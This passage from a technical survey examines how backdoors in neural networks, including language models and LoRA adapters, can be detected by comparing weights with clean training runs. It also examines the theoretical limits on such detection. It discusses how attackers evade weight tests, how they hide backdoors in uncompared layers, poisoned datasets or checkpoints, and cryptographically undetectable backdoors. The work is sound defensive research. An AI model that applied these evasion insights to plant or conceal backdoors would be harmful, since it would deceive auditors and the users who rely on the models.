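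Moving a detection technique from one kind of task to another is harder. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that the IARPA teams had to do significant work for each new domain. One team extracted simple statistics from the weights, such as extremes, averages and singular values, and trained a separate classifier for each round. The classifiers' AUC was 0.95 and 0.99 in two rounds on networks that control a simulated agent and 0.95 for language processing, but 0.75 for object detection. In three rounds on malware detectors, it was 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72.

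The same team found that detection became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. A larger network has more spare capacity, so the backdoor can consist of many small changes instead of a few large ones. The classifier also has more weights to choose from, so it needs more examples to avoid fitting chance patterns. Reese and colleagues caution that differences between architectures make the effect of size hard to isolate.

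Clean-only detection also gets harder as networks get larger. Suppose a backdoor adds 1,000 to the sum of squared deviations, measured in units of each weight's normal spread. If 10,000 independent weights contribute to the sum, its standard deviation among clean networks is about 141, so the backdoor raises the sum by about seven standard deviations. With a million weights, the standard deviation is about 1,414, so the same backdoor raises the sum by only about 0.7 standard deviations, well within the normal range.

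For language models, the published results cover mostly small networks and narrow tasks. Huster and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.97 in a round on question answering. An earlier round covered three language tasks and three architectures, including RoBERTa. It had only about 23 training networks for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the nine classifiers did poorly. After they added networks from the released test set, all nine reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. On question answering, the largest architecture was the hardest.

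Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved security problem and call traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Their main reasons are that the number of possible text inputs is enormous and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Both are strong objections to trigger inversion, which has to search for the trigger. They matter less for weight analysis, which doesn't run the model on any input. Weight analysis is instead limited by the size of the models and the cost of obtaining enough comparable examples.

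Low-rank adapters reduce both difficulties, because they are small and each one takes a short fine-tuning run. Yu and colleagues cite PEFTGuard (2025), a detector that learns from labelled examples of this kind of fine-tuning. A comparison of adapter weights has to allow for another symmetry. Doubling every number in B while halving every number in A leaves BA, the product of an adapter's two matrices, unchanged. More generally, (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible matrix R. Comparing the products, or their singular values, avoids treating these equivalent adapters as different, but it doesn't remove the real differences between adapters trained from different seeds.

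### The three approaches side by side

| | Single-network test (Q) | Comparison with clean runs (weight mixture) | Detector trained on labelled networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender needs | the last layer of the suspect | the suspect's weights, trusted data, the recipe, 18 or more reference runs and further runs for the threshold | dozens to thousands of clean and backdoored networks, and the suspect's weights or outputs |
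| What it assumes | the trigger works on every class and raises one row's average | the backdoor moves the weights further than clean runs differ | the suspect resembles the training networks, and its backdoor has effects in common with theirs |
| Successful tests | 98% of polygon triggers caught, with 3.8% false alarms | AUC of 1.0 for 22 backdoored FaceNet networks with two trained layers | AUC of 0.89 to 1.0 for linear classification in five IARPA rounds |
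| Less successful tests | 64% caught, with 11% false alarms, on more varied backdoors | AUC of 0.45 to 0.78, depending on the layer, after training more of FaceNet with ArcFace | AUC of 0.52 in a round with different data and triggers |

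## Which backdoors can a comparison with clean weights not reveal?

If backdoored networks had exactly the same distribution of weights as clean ones, no test of the weights could distinguish them, and a rule that flagged 90% of the backdoored networks would also flag 90% of the clean ones. Most backdoors change the distribution somewhat, and the size of that change limits how well any test can work. A comparison with clean runs can also miss a backdoor if it lies in a part of the system that the defender doesn't compare, or if the reference networks contain it too.

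### A limit on every test

Let P₀ be the distribution of clean networks' weights and P₁ that of backdoored networks' weights. A test is a set A of weights that raise the alarm. Its false-alarm rate F is the probability of A under P₀, and its detection rate D is the probability of A under P₁. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. Therefore

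D − F = P₁(A) − P₀(A) ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

Tests that decide partly at random obey the same limit, because their rates are averages over such sets.

Suppose a network's only weight is low, medium or high, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in clean networks and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in backdoored ones. Flagging only high weights gives D − F = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Flagging medium and high weights gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is the total variation distance. The best set to flag always contains the weights that are more probable in backdoored networks than in clean ones.

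For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation and means δ standard deviations apart, the largest difference comes from a threshold halfway between the means:

TV = 2Φ(δ/2) − 1

For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, so the detection rate is Φ(δ − 2.33), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian below x.

| Distance between the means (standard deviations) | Largest possible D − F | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
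|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 95% |

At a distance of one standard deviation, the test catches 69% of backdoored networks and flags 31% of clean ones, a difference of 0.38. A false alarm rate of 31% is too high for most auditors.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that if half of the suspect networks have backdoors, a detector's average error is at least 1/2 − TV/2. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and poisoned training data. The bound applies to a detector that sees the training data and knows both distributions. A detector that sees only the trained weights can't do better, because the weights contain no information about the poison that wasn't already in the data.

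A large total variation distance means that a good test exists, but the defender may not know which one it is. Suppose a backdoor shifts each of 1,600 independent weights by 0.1 standard deviations. The combined distance is √(1,600 × 0.1²) = 4 standard deviations, so a test that used the direction of every shift would catch 95% of these backdoors at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A defender with only clean examples doesn't know the directions. If she adds up the squared deviations instead, the backdoor raises the sum by 16 on average. The sum has a standard deviation of about 57 across clean networks, so she would catch only about 2% of the backdoors at the same false-alarm rate.

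Pichler and colleagues also prove that no detector of this kind can handle every attack. If the number of possible training examples is infinite, any detector given only the clean distribution will do no better than random guessing against some combination of clean data and attack. If the number is finite, guaranteeing an error rate below 50% requires a training set whose size grows roughly with the square root of that number. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ training images. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still work in specific scenarios. A defender who compares weights relies on one such scenario, in which the backdoor changes the weights more than clean runs differ from one another.

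### Parts that the defender doesn't compare

A test can detect a backdoor better than chance only if the backdoor changes the distribution of what the test examines. For example, if a test examines one layer, and that layer has the same distribution in backdoored and clean networks, the total variation distance between the two distributions is zero, and the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

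In the first FaceNet experiment, Unnervik and Marcel also trained the batch normalization layer but left it out of the distribution. A defender could easily include it by appending each output's batch normalization values to the matching row of the weight matrix.

Results from other networks are a poor guide to which layers will reveal a backdoor. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, how a backdoor shows up in the weights varies with the task and the depth of the network. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a study of low-rank adapters in which clean and backdoored weights differed much more in later layers than in early ones. But in Khilar's own fully fine-tuned language models, the backdoor showed clearly in the early layers.

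Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model with its starting checkpoint and a few clean fine-tunes. It then names the word, or piece of a word, to which the changed weights respond most unusually. By scanning layers near the input, it correctly named part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the backdoor lay entirely above those layers, the method succeeded for 4 of 8 models if the scan moved on to higher layers, and for none of 16 if it didn't. (In four of those 16, the backdoor itself had weakened or stopped working.)

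The remedy is to check every layer. If the supplier claims to have left a layer unchanged, comparing it bit by bit with the public checkpoint takes almost no effort. Each of the other layers needs its own distribution. Storing all 24 million of FaceNet's weights for the 117 clean runs in the earlier estimate would take about 11 gigabytes instead of 430 megabytes. The loss of sensitivity is a bigger drawback than the storage, because a backdoor has to stand out more when the defender tests more layers.

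A backdoor can also lie outside the weights, in a network's architecture, in the software that runs it or in the hardware. Jia and colleagues exclude these cases, in which every weight may be exactly what clean training would produce. A face recognition system can also fail because of its stored faces. If somebody saves Mrs. Balk's embedding under Mr. Atkinson's name, the system will confuse the two people even though the network is clean.

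The defender can rule out altered code by implementing the architecture herself from its published description and loading only the weights from the supplier's file. Comparing the outputs of the supplier's program with those of her own on ordinary images wouldn't be enough, since hidden code could stay inactive until a trigger appeared. Rebuilding the network takes some engineering, and it protects users only if they run the rebuilt version. It also leaves the hardware unchecked.

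### Poisoned reference data

A supplier may have trained the suspect network on a public photo dataset that somebody had already poisoned. If the defender trains her reference networks on the same dataset, they can learn the same backdoor, and the suspect network will then look normal.

For example, suppose clean networks average 10.0 on some measure, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the backdoor raises the average to 10.5. If all the reference networks have the backdoor, they also average 10.5. The detector would then accept a backdoored suspect that scores 10.5 and flag a clean network that scores 10.0, which is five standard deviations from the reference average.

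Training each reference run on a different random part of a poisoned dataset doesn't make the runs clean. If the dataset contains 33 poisoned photographs and each run uses a random 70% of the images, a typical run still includes about 23 of them. Adding more reference runs would only give a more precise estimate of the weights of backdoored networks.

The defender can try to clean the data first. Unnervik and Marcel describe two earlier methods that train a network on the whole dataset and examine its activations for each image. Images with unusual activations, or with activations that form a separate cluster, are probably poisoned, so the defender removes them and trains again. According to Unnervik and Marcel, a drawback of such methods is that they need the poisoned images and an assumption such as the largest share of the data that could be poisoned. Here the defender has the poisoned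 images but doesn't know which they are. Cleaning requires at least one more training run and probably removes some good images. Jia and colleagues also warn that some newer attacks evade both methods.

She could also look through the photographs. If Mr. Atkinson and Mrs. Balk each had 33 photographs, half of the images labelled "Atkinson" would show Mrs. Balk with a checkerboard in the corner. At one second per image, checking all 494,414 photographs in CASIA-WebFace would take about 137 hours. She would probably miss clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker slightly distorts images and leaves their labels correct.

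Training the reference networks on an independent dataset, which Unnervik and Marcel suggested for a different reason, would keep them from sharing the suspect network's poisoned data. But changing the dataset may also change the weights, so the defender would first have to check that clean networks trained on the two datasets have similar weights.

### A starting checkpoint with a backdoor

The same problem arises if the suspect and the reference networks all start from a checkpoint that already has a backdoor. Let θ₀ be the checkpoint's weights, and let Δₛ and Δᵣ be the changes that fine-tuning makes to the suspect and to a reference network. The difference between the two networks is

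(θ₀ + Δₛ) − (θ₀ + Δᵣ) = Δₛ − Δᵣ

If the suspect model and the clean runs start from the same checkpoint, comparing their weights can't reveal a backdoor that was already in it, because the checkpoint's weights cancel in the subtraction. Fine-tuning on clean data often leaves such a backdoor in place. After Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored language models for one pass over clean data, the triggers still worked 99% of the time on average.

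Nothing suggests that the public weights from which Unnervik and Marcel started had a backdoor, but their experiment couldn't have revealed one.

A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that the defender has the same checkpoint that the publisher released. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't show that the publisher's training was sound. To check that, she would have to treat the checkpoint as suspect too and train comparable networks from scratch. Full training runs are expensive, and the networks would have their neurons in different orders, so she would need to replace the weight mixture with sorted weights or a comparison of behaviour.

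If the publisher saved the weights at regular intervals, she could repeat the training in stretches, as in RTTD. Repeating every stretch on six other servers would take six times as much computation as the original training. Jia and colleagues also mention secure hardware and cryptographic proofs that a server followed the agreed training procedure, but they consider both far too expensive at present.

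### Backdoors that are undetectable in theory

An attacker who knows the test may keep the weight changes small. Jia and colleagues found that an informed attacker could evade detection by their distance measure, which covers all the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, even with access to all the weights.

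A backdoor can be cryptographically undetectable even when the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored weights is large. A test that distinguishes them then exists in principle, but running it would take an impossible amount of computation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger result for one class of networks, where the distance itself is small and so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

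These proofs apply to particular classes of model. The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs that are whole numbers in a limited range. FaceNet's first layer is trained, so the theorem doesn't cover it. However, Khilar lists a newer proof for pretrained image networks, including vision transformers, so a defender can't assume that such proofs will apply only to unusual architectures.

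A better reason to doubt that they apply to ordinary poisoning is that the known cryptographic backdoors all rely on something other than poisoned labels, such as direct control over the weights or the randomness in training, as Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. With ordinary poisoning, the network has to learn the attacker's secret rule from labelled examples. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn, and otherwise a defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training.

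Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using 10,000 trigger examples. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and models the defender trained to recognize the triggers reached 85–93%. When the rule resembled a hard cryptographic problem, both kinds of model stayed near 50%, the accuracy of guessing.

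This result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor. A defender who compares weights usually has no trigger examples, and the result doesn't cover an outside trainer who edits the weights directly. But it does show that poisoned labels can't keep a backdoor secret the way cryptography keeps a key secret.

Only experiments can show whether ordinary poisoning moves the weights far enough to notice. *SilentCall* (2026) compared poisoned and benign fine-tunes of two open-weight models after almost the same number of training steps. By a measure based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the poisoned weights had moved 1.25 to 1.95 times as far as the benign ones. Khilar's 14 ordinary backdoors and the 22 in the first FaceNet experiment also left detectable traces. In the second FaceNet experiment, the weight mixture mostly missed the backdoors.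 Those backdoors also came from ordinary poisoning, so the undetectability proofs don't explain the failure.

Even an undetectable backdoor may be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it or having access to the weights. This works only for some tasks, depending on the structure of their correct answers.
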